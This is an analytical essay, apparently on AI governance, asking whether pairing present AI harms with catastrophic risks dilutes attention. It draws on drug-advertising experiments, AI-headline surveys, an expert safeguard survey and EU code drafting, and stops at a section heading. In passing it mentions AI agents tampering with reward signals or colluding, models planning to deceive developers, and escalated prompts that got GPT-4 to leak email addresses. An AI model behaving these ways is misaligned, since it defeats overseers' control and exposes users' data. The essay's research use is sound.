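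Sivanathan and Kakkar think people judge a list by averaging its items when they should be adding them up. Suppose a drug has two side effects with severities of 9 and 8 out of 10, for an average of 8.5. Two more side effects, with severities of 3 and 2, would make the drug worse and raise the total from 17 to 22, but they would lower the average to 5.5.

Dilution shrinks if people give the grave items more weight. With triple weight on the 9 and the 8, the average of all four is

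(3×9 + 3×8 + 3 + 2) / (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 56 / 8 = 7

The participants must have been weighting the items in some such way, because their ratings fell far less than they would have under simple averaging. The Lunesta advertisement, for example, listed two major effects (uncontrollable shaking and problems with attention) and two minor ones (dry mouth and headache). No group read about the minor effects alone, but suppose people would have rated those at 2 out of 7. Simple averaging would then have lowered the rating from 4.41 to about 3.2. The actual rating was 4.09, which fits people giving a major effect between six and seven times the weight of a minor one. So these people were quite good, though not perfect, at telling the two kinds apart.

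By the same arithmetic, a new item lowers a list's average only if it is milder than the existing average. Adding an 8 to a list of 9 and 8 lowers the average only slightly, from 8.5 to about 8.3, and adding a 9 to a list of 3 and 2 raises it from 2.5 to about 4.7. If people do average, putting bioweapons on a list of modest harms should make the whole list seem more serious.

### Red type and shorter lists

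In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group of 204 people read the complete list with the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, practically the same as the 5.85 from people who read only about the major effects, so the formatting eliminated the dilution without shortening the list.

Sivanathan and Kakkar take this as evidence for averaging, because the red type would lead people to give the major effects more weight. But big red letters may also be alarming in themselves. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a group who saw only the major effects, also in red. The distinction may not matter much to someone designing a list, since the emphasis worked in either case.

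Zikmund-Fisher (2017) called the dilution effect counterintuitive in *More risks can feel less risky*, a commentary in the same journal. That is a good reason for independent replication, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest study is a trial by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drug advertising, which wanted to know for its own reasons whether the risk lists were too long.

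Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, recruited 500 adults with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched a television advertisement for a drug treating their condition. Some versions had the original risk statement, while others kept only risks that were serious and that patients could act on. Half the versions also told viewers that the list was incomplete. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, reports that the shorter statements cut the number of risks from 17 to 8 for the depression drug, from 11 to 6 for the insomnia drug and from 6 to 4 for the cholesterol drug.

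In all three groups, viewers of the shorter statements recalled the serious risks better. In the depression and insomnia groups, they also recognised those risks more accurately. The statement's length significantly affected how severe people thought the risks were only in the depression group, where the statement was shortened the most.

This is weak support for the dilution effect. If about 250 people in each illness group saw each length of statement, the trial had roughly a 90% chance in each group of detecting an effect as large as the pooled 0.285, and three opportunities to do so. For an effect as small as Cymbalta's, the chance in each group was only about 50%. The trial can't rule out a small dilution effect, but it makes a large, general one less likely.

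The two sets of results also differ on memory. People remembered the serious risks better after a shorter list in the FDA trial, but after a longer one in the Cymbalta experiment. The size of the cut may explain this. Sivanathan and Kakkar removed three minor items in three seconds, whereas Betts and colleagues removed more than half of a very long list. An organisation that goes from eight AI risks to ten may notice little difference, while one that goes from eight to seventeen could well lose track of some.

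Public Citizen (2018), a consumer advocacy organisation, criticised the trial on other grounds. It argued that the trial made no true like-for-like comparison between the groups, that it presented the risks only in audio, although audio and text together work better, and that the differences in recall were very small. Public Citizen wanted companies to keep disclosing every important risk but to make the most serious ones more prominent, much like the red type.

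Two more FDA studies suggest that emphasis can achieve much of what people expect from a shorter list. Aikin, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer responses to framing statements preceding the major risk statement*, showed 1,961 adults advertisements for drugs against arthritis, lung cancer or diabetes. A line just before the list of risks described them as severe and life-threatening, as serious, or simply as reactions. The wording changed how severe people thought the risks were and how much they feared them.

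*An Examination of Superimposed Text in DTC TV Ads* (O'Donoghue, 2018) reported a trial of on-screen text size with 1,272 people. Those who saw the smallest text recalled 2.04 risks on average, against 2.33 for those who saw the largest. People who saw the small text also had a more favourable attitude to the drug. *Taking Repeated Exposure into Account* (Betts, 2018) reported a trial in which 601 people with seasonal allergies saw an advertisement one, two or four times during an hour of television. They recalled only 1.09 of its seven risks on average. Repetition improved their memory of the risks but didn't change how likely or how serious they thought the risks were. As with Cymbalta, how well people remembered a danger didn't always match how seriously they took it.

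### Who wanted the shorter list

The FDA considered changing its rules based on this kind of evidence. In August 2017, it asked for comments in *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017) on limiting the lists in broadcast advertisements to risks that were severe, serious or actionable. An actionable risk was one that a patient could recognise and act on. Each advertisement would include a notice that other risks existed. The FDA also asked about opening lines that would signal how dangerous a drug was.

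Much of the support came from the companies that would have to read out the lists. *Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the industry lobby PhRMA agreed that long lists led people to play down the most important risks. But PhRMA wanted the list to cover only risks that were both serious and actionable, which would have left out a life-threatening reaction the patient could do nothing to avoid. The drug company Eli Lilly objected to fixed categories of severity and asked for more flexible wording.

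As this episode shows, an argument for shortening a list of AI risks to the gravest ones can attract companies that mainly want fewer duties. The dispute then becomes about which risks count as grave. Loss of control could easily be left off the list if a risk must be actionable to qualify.

US policy has since moved in the other direction. In September 2025 the US health department announced that it would make companies include full safety warnings in their advertisements. HHS (2025) cited research on drug spending, prescribing and emotional appeals, but none on how many risks a viewer can take in. The rule was still being prepared in July 2026, when the FDA classed it as economically significant (Coats 2026, *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio*). The experiments had been available to officials for years but don't seem to have settled the matter.

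### From side effects to AI risks

Sivanathan and Kakkar asked people to judge a drug's side effects as a whole. Nobody rated the danger of suicidal thoughts separately, so the experiments show that mild side effects make the whole package seem less grave, but not that they make the grave one seem less grave. The overall judgment is the one that matters to a patient, who takes the whole drug or none of it. A regulator with a combined list of AI risks can deal with each risk separately, so an average across the list has little practical meaning.

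Some people still have to form an overall view. A minister may read a one-page summary and decide whether AI deserves a new agency, and a company's board may see a single score for a new model. If staff calculate that score by averaging, the arithmetic dilutes serious risks even without any psychological bias. A model that scored 9 out of 10 on weapons and 2 on each of eleven other risks would average about 2.6, and a board that saw only this number would think the model was fairly safe. A simple fix is to report the highest score or set a separate limit for each risk.

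Algorithmic bias is also more serious than a side effect like dry mouth. The Dutch fraud system, for example, pushed families into poverty. Under the averaging account, adding a harm that people already consider serious should lower the overall judgment only a little, and the public seems to consider bias serious. Respondents in an experiment described below rated the potential impact of AI's immediate harms about as highly as that of its existential risks. Other items on NIST's list, such as unlicensed copying, may be closer to minor side effects like headaches.

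Participants listened to a commercial for 78 seconds and had no duty to act on it, while a regulator has months, specialist staff and perhaps a legal obligation to act on each item. These advantages should keep the regulator from averaging the risks by mistake, but they don't prevent a shortage of staff, which is the problem in the multitask model. The drug experiments are therefore relevant to how outsiders see a list, but much less relevant to how an agency or a company spends its budget.

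### Headlines about extinction

Experiments on AI risk itself offer a more direct test. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru have argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument and find too little causal evidence for it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three experiments on a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

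Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

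In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second study, in May 2024, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, in June 2024, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

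The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. For the distraction argument, the important results are the effects of those same headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
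|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few would fall below 0.05 by luck, so they also adjusted the P values upwards.

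Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only one of the six is significant after adjustment. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which was clearly significant before adjustment and missed the usual threshold by 0.001 afterwards. This result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, because a distraction effect might appear in perceived impact. After reading about extinction, a person could still think biased hiring is likely but come to see it as less serious.

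The third study gives a reason to doubt the fall of 0.42 in the second. Its estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted P of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. The second study's result may have been a fluke, or something about that study may have made a real difference, such as its British participants or having each person rate only one statement of each kind. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. It seems fair to say that the headlines had no large effect on concern about present harms, and that a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

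People in every group in the third study thought AI was less able and less likely to cause existential risks than immediate ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though they were asked to imagine that each outcome had occurred. Equal ratings are strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Some respondents may have found it hard to separate how bad an outcome would be from how seriously they took it.

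None of these experiments tested a combined risk list, because each group read headlines about only one kind of risk. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, not the reverse. The same design could test the reverse, since one group read only about immediate harms. Participants can also rate every risk a 9 without giving anything up, whereas an agency that hires a biosecurity expert may have to do without a lawyer.

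### Worry and attention

Data on searches and grants are cruder than an experiment, but they reflect what people did outside a survey. Public interest in extinction from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most advanced systems and leading researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation compared with the months before, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by about half of one. Both should have fallen if interest in extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons did fall, by half a standard deviation.

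Interest in all AI topics was growing because ChatGPT had just come out, so rising searches alone prove little. After adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Of 14 topics, people and organisations concerned with present harms, searches fell detectably for two, rose for two, and showed no clear change for the other ten. The calculation assumes that nothing else was driving both kinds of search, which is hard to believe of a year with so much AI news.

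Funders also kept supporting organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute also grew. These are only a handful of grants, and foundations can take a year or more to change their priorities. Nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction debate.

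Attention does look scarce when the number of slots is fixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That may have been a sensible division of labour.

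Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the broader idea that people can only worry so much, so a new danger pushes out an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it suddenly added a frightening new risk while climate change was still a threat. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

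Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, separated worry from attention. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. This fits the AI evidence fairly well. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry and found no consistent trade-off, while a summit programme concerns attention and did involve a trade-off. A combined list might therefore reduce the time a committee spends on weapons without making anyone less concerned about them.

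The pandemic is an imperfect guide to AI risks, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate problems handled by separate agencies, while AI risks share a subject and often a regulator. The shared subject might help concern spread from one risk to another, and the positive estimates in the headline experiments are slight evidence of this. But competition for the regulator's time is also more likely when the risks fall to the same one.

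### Whether bundles win support

Testing the legitimation claim requires a different experiment, one that measures whether a package attracts people whom its parts would not. The best-known example is from climate policy. In *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) showed Americans climate packages with randomly varied contents. Packages that also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee won more support than packages without them.

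The vote-trading argument predicts this result, and because the experiment used random variation, it is much stronger evidence than the history of any single law. But the extra items were popular measures with concrete benefits for many households, so the experiment shows only that popular additions help a package. An unpopular addition could presumably do harm. Support for the whole package also doesn't show that people now like the climate measures more, since some may want the minimum wage enough to accept the climate part.

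If people average the items in a policy package, as they seem to average side effects, then adding a moderately popular measure to a very popular one would make the package less attractive. Averaging would not change a vote between the package and no law at all, because an average is positive whenever the total is positive. A bloc that values one rule at +3 and another at −1 would still vote yes, with an average of +1 instead of a total of +2, though its members might campaign for the package less enthusiastically.

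The closest evidence on AI concerns single messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

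They conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and that the resulting public pressure will create demand for structural measures that also reduce AI's other risks. This is close to the legitimation claim. The message test supports the advice to campaigners, but the effect on policy is a prediction. Legislators who want to please voters worried about their children could pass a law on chatbots for teenagers and put off action on weapons and loss of control for another year.

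It is also unclear whether algorithmic bias would be the popular part of an AI bundle. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories of AI bias, like stories of extinction, can seem abstract and remote from daily life. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that their respondents considered bias one of the most pressing harms, along with misinformation and job losses. These findings could both be right, because people can consider a problem pressing without being ready to sign a petition about it. If so, a list that pairs bias with catastrophe would attract plenty of agreement but relatively few campaigners, and protections for workers or children would do more than bias to build support for the other items on the list.

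An AI version of the climate experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read about a law that requires testing advanced models for weapons risks, either alone or combined with rules on biased hiring or children's chatbots. They could then offer supporters of the combined laws an amendment that drops the weapons tests. If most of the people drawn by the extra rules accepted it, combining the rules would have increased support for the law without building lasting support for its provision on catastrophic risk.

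## Expert surveys and comparisons: whether the same safeguards serve both kinds of risk

A longer list of risks need not divide effort if one safeguard reduces several of them. Suppose a law requires companies to let outside auditors test each new model. If the same tests can detect both discrimination and help with weapons, adding discrimination to the law costs a company almost nothing. But if each risk needs its own tests, data and staff, the law's single requirement involves two separate sets of work. Surveys and literature reviews mostly compare safeguards by name, so it helps to check what work each safeguard involves.

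### What 76 experts thought in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safeguards that makers of large AI models could adopt. Of these experts, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and eight on critical infrastructure. The experts rated how far they agreed that each safeguard would effectively reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious dangers to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. The survey can be used to compare safeguards against bias with safeguards against CBRN risks, but it can't show which ones help against loss of control, another catastrophic risk, because that wasn't one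 of the four.

Uuk and colleagues prioritized eight safeguards. The table gives the percentage of experts who agreed that each would work, showing the lowest and highest figures across the risks.

| Safeguard | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Outside audits before release | 62% | 87% | 25 |
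| Outside checks on a company's own testing | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| Risk officers, board committees and internal audit | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Risk limits set by a third party that halt work | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 |

The first three also did well when the experts chose the ten safeguards that would work best together. Nearly two-thirds of the experts included outside audits. In their comments, experts compared incident reporting to aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent accidents. They valued outside audits because a company that wants to release its model may overlook problems. They liked assessment before release because it can catch a danger before anyone gets hurt. None of these reasons is specific to one risk, which probably explains why the three safeguards scored well on all four risks.

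The gaps suggest which safeguards carry over from one risk to another. Whistleblower protections, which help with any problem an employee notices, have the smallest gap, and filtering has the largest. A filter can look for the genetic sequence of a virus, but unfair treatment may not be visible in any single answer. In comments on other safeguards, experts thought that identity checks on customers, emergency drills and removing specific knowledge from a model would do more against CBRN than against bias. Training a model to avoid harmful answers seemed better suited to everyday prejudice, because a determined attacker can often get round it.

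Experts had doubts of this kind about even the three most popular safeguards. Some thought incident reporting was less effective for bias, and several thought pre-release assessment worked better for CBRN because the danger is more concrete and easier to test for. One expert suggested that audits were most useful for well-defined risks such as bias or CBRN, but others doubted that auditors would reliably find bias.

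These ratings are expert opinions, not measurements of the safeguards' effects. The experts also had to assume that the law required each safeguard, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions largely exclude the problem the dilution claim describes, because a company with enough skilled staff and a watchful regulator has little reason to neglect anything on its list. The ratings also ignored cost, so they can't be used to estimate k, the multitask model's measure of how work on one risk affects the cost of work on another.

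There are other reasons to treat the percentages cautiously:

- Everyone could rate every risk. Only 12 of the 76 specialised in CBRN, so most of the opinions on CBRN safeguards came from people in other fields, although they could answer "I don't know".
- Experts rated all four risks side by side in one table for each safeguard, which may have encouraged similar answers.
- Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and only six of those who completed the survey worked in industry. Another 29 started and gave up.
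- The ranking may depend on who answers and how the question is put. In an earlier exercise with 15 people at an AI safety conference, risk limits that halt work came first and incident reporting missed the top five. That exercise asked about systemic risks as a whole instead of one at a time.

The experts answered in August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. At least 91% of them thought each of the 27 safeguards was technically feasible, but those views are now out of date. The differences between bias and CBRN are likely to last longer because they come from the nature of the harms.

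### Shared topics in two research fields

If the same safeguards serve both kinds of risk, researchers who study present harms and those who study catastrophic risks should be working on some of the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for such problems in 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from a collection of AI safety research that includes work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics and safety research match the two kinds of risk only roughly, because safety researchers also study ordinary failures, such as a model that performs badly on unfamiliar data.

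Ethics and safety researchers both work on models that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, conditions that differ from those in training, and malicious use. But they often have different goals when they study the same topic. Ethics researchers study explanations of automated decisions, including explanations that give the affected person nothing to act on. Safety researchers examine a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. An explanation that helps someone appeal a refused loan would probably not reveal whether a model was planning to deceive its developers.

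Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Racial disparities, facial recognition, management by algorithm and the lack of any way to appeal are mostly ethics topics, while it is mostly safety researchers who study AI agents that improve themselves, tamper with their own reward signals or collude with each other. The fields also use different methods. Working with affected people to design a system is common in ethics papers and almost absent from safety papers, and most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits appear only in safety papers.

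Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much each field deals with the other. A language model scored every paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined ideas from both fields without much discussion of the other field's positions, 59 combined ideas and also discussed those positions directly, and 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach.

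The two fields are less hostile to each other than the 95.4% figure might suggest. A paper on stopping users from bypassing a chatbot's safeguards counts as disengaged if it never discusses ethics, even if its method would block racist abuse as well as weapons advice. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field at least in passing. The scoring was also imperfect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including 100 that the language model had classed as disengaged. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't come from independent judgments. The exact percentage may be off, but most papers are clearly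 disengaged.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's most useful evidence for the dilution claim is about safeguards that interfere with each other. They cite Weidinger and colleagues' observation that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups, and Ghazi and colleagues' proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than doing either alone. These look like cases where k is positive. But toxic speech and bias are both present harms, so moving catastrophic risks to a separate list wouldn't resolve that conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact, which would be much better evidence than a count of shared topics.

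### Who works with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%.

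There is a catch. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields. The 83.1% seems to leave these mixed authors out. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every link between the fields, that works out at about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a field is then

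(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the headline figure exactly, which leaves no room for links to anyone else. So specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, but about half of authors with at least two papers aren't clearly specialists in either field.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most research networks have a few very well-connected people, so this is little evidence about ethics and safety in particular. A stronger sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of authors from opposite fields were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled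 labels.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether safeguards overlap, since a bias researcher can use a safety researcher's testing software without meeting its author. It may matter more for staffing, because a company that wants one team to cover both kinds of risk will find few specialists in one who have worked with specialists in the other, though many people have published on both.

### What 18 frameworks cover

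Drafters of frameworks agree more about some risks than others. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compared eight categories of risk with 18 laws, standards and catalogues. They work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and the categories are the company's own. Counting only the close matches in their comparison gives the following:

| Category of risk | Frameworks with a close match, out of 18 |
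|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 |
| Security and misuse | 11 |
| Reliability | 9 |
| Governance | 8 |
| AI agents | 5 |
| Environmental impact | 4 |

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the five frameworks that cover them closely, three were built for agents: AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The other two are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and a catalogue called AIR 2024, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues omit AIR 2024 when they discuss the result. They attribute the gap in coverage to timing, since the binding frameworks took years to negotiate and agents spread in about 18 months. A broad list therefore won't necessarily cover a new risk, and a specialised framework may cover it sooner.

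The comparison is less useful for catastrophic risks because it has no row for CBRN or loss of control. CBRN weapons would presumably fall under misuse, but a close match on misuse could equally refer to fraud. The closest term to loss of control is "loss of meaningful human control", which belongs to a category that Eticas is still developing and hasn't published.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show one way a long set of requirements can involve less work than it seems. They connect a single risk, the leaking of personal data, to seven frameworks, so a company could use one set of test results as evidence for all seven. This saves work when several lists name the same risk, but it doesn't show that a privacy test provides any evidence about weapons risks.

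### One shared safeguard and two that diverge

Incident reporting is probably the best candidate for a safeguard that serves both kinds of risk. Bias testing and CBRN testing could both be called "model testing", but they need very different arrangements.

| | Incident reporting | Bias testing | CBRN testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Harm that occurred or nearly did | Worse treatment of some groups | Real help towards a weapon |
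| Main timing | After something goes wrong | While people use the system | Before release |
| People needed | Company staff and a regulator | Users of the system and affected groups | Vetted specialists |
| Can details be public? | Often | Usually | Rarely |

To report an incident, someone has to notice it, judge whether it is serious, record what happened and tell an authority, which can then look for patterns and warn others. The same office could handle reports of a leak of private conversations and of a chatbot that helped someone grow a pathogen. Adding another kind of incident might take only a new box on the form and some training. Some incidents would still need to be handled differently. The EU code, for example, sets different deadlines for different incidents, and a detailed public report on a weapons incident could help the next attacker.

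Incident reporting works least well for bias. Suppose a hiring system accepts 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. Each woman's rejection looks ordinary to her and to the company. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need records for about 850 men and 850 women. The reporting office could still help if the rules required companies to compare acceptance rates regularly and report large gaps. But collecting the data and running the comparison is most of the work of a bias test.

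That work depends heavily on where people use the system. The same language model might rank job applicants for an employer and answer tenants' questions for a landlord. Its developer can check for stereotypes before release, but only the employer knows who got an interview. Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide bias into three problems that need separate audits. To check for unequal outcomes, auditors need statistics on people's race, sex, age or disability. To check for demeaning portrayals, they need to read the content closely and consult the communities concerned. To catch bias that builds up through feedback, they need to monitor the system over time. Wider access helps, and experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues pointed out that it could let minority groups test models without a large financial barrier.

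A developer can do much more about CBRN risks before release, because the main question is what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Testers need to know which parts of making a weapon are difficult, and whether the model's advice would get a person past them. Few people have that knowledge, and much of it is too dangerous to publish. Several experts in the same survey questioned whether outside evaluation firms had enough expertise in areas like CBRN, and one suggestion was to give government evaluators access to a model's inner workings. Public participation improves a bias audit, but in a CBRN test it could reveal the information that the test is meant to keep from spreading.

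The two kinds of testing share some techniques. Eticas's worked example uses published results on whether GPT-4 would reveal email addresses that a user had given it. The model revealed none when simply asked, but it revealed them 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a disclosure and 84% after three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result, because an average would hide how easily its protection failed. CBRN testers can also escalate their prompts until a model's safeguards fail, and they could use much of the same software to send prompts and record answers.

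In a hypothetical case, CBRN and bias tests share software that takes 40 days of staff time, and each set of tests takes another 30. A company that already tests for CBRN risks could add bias tests in 30 days, while a company starting from nothing would need 70 to test only for bias. But if the first company has only 70 days of staff time in total, it must find the extra 30 somewhere, possibly by cutting CBRN tests. Overlap reduces the work a combined list requires, but it prevents dilution only if staff time grows enough to cover the work the risks don't share.

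### Nine priority steps in a broad framework

A framework can also try to protect the most important work by marking it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, do this in voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. They adapted NIST's general framework for developers of the largest models. It covers everything from privacy and fairness to weapons and loss of control, but they treat nine steps as the minimum:

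1. Revisit the other steps before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release.
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the organisation is best placed to assess and manage.
3. Set limits on how much risk is acceptable.
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects on people.
5. Identify whether the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm.
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses.
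7. Track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.
8. Put controls in place, such as independent audits and staged release.
9. Report risks to regulators, users, affected communities and others.

These are priorities among tasks, and most of the nine apply to both kinds of risk. The fourth step, for example, covers toxic content, disinformation, weapons and effects on fundamental rights. For the fifth, Barrett and colleagues list six possible sources of severe harm, including "correlated bias and discrimination" as well as CBRN and loss of control.

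Correlated bias is bias that repeats wherever people use the same model. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each with a different screening tool that has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, all ten tools will wrongly reject the applicant about once in 10 million cases. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 20%. Barrett and colleagues therefore have a reason to rank some discrimination among the gravest risks, and a simple division between present harms and catastrophic risks would miss it.

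The guidance includes detailed fairness testing but places it outside the nine steps, along with the detailed sections on safety, security and privacy. A developer that did only the minimum could therefore ask whether its model might discriminate on a large scale without running the full set of fairness tests.

The ranking only partly answers the dilution claim. It helps a busy company see which tasks it should not skip, and the seventh step addresses the problem described by the multitask model, that people neglect whatever they can't measure. But tracking a risk can mean no more than adding a line to a spreadsheet. A company could also complete the red-teaming step with a thorough search for offensive language and a brief check for weapons knowledge. Ranking the tasks doesn't prevent this, because the company still chooses how to divide its effort within each task.

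The third step could do more, especially combined with the first. If a developer sets a separate limit for each grave risk and refuses to release a model that exceeds any of them, good results on bias can't make up for bad results on weapons. The limits would have to be demanding, and someone would have to check the tests behind them, but under this guidance developers set their own limits and follow them voluntarily. Nobody has compared how developers spend their time with and without the nine priorities. A company short of staff might do only the nine steps, in which case the ranking would protect the search for catastrophic risks partly at the expense of detailed work on fairness and privacy.

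## A drafting record: how discrimination left the EU code's required list

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required every signatory to assess the risk of discrimination, but the final version did not. The drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, so readers can see when discrimination's status changed and what people argued about it. The code therefore provides a test, though only one, of the idea that drafters settle on whatever nobody opposes.

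The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. The code covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other firms' products. The risk list is in a chapter on safety and security that applies only to makers of the most advanced models. The drafters, independent experts selected by the European Commission's AI Office, assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

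The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models and that can spread at scale through products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

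Both sides of the later dispute could appeal to this definition. It mentions fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler systems discriminate too.

### Six risks, then five, then four

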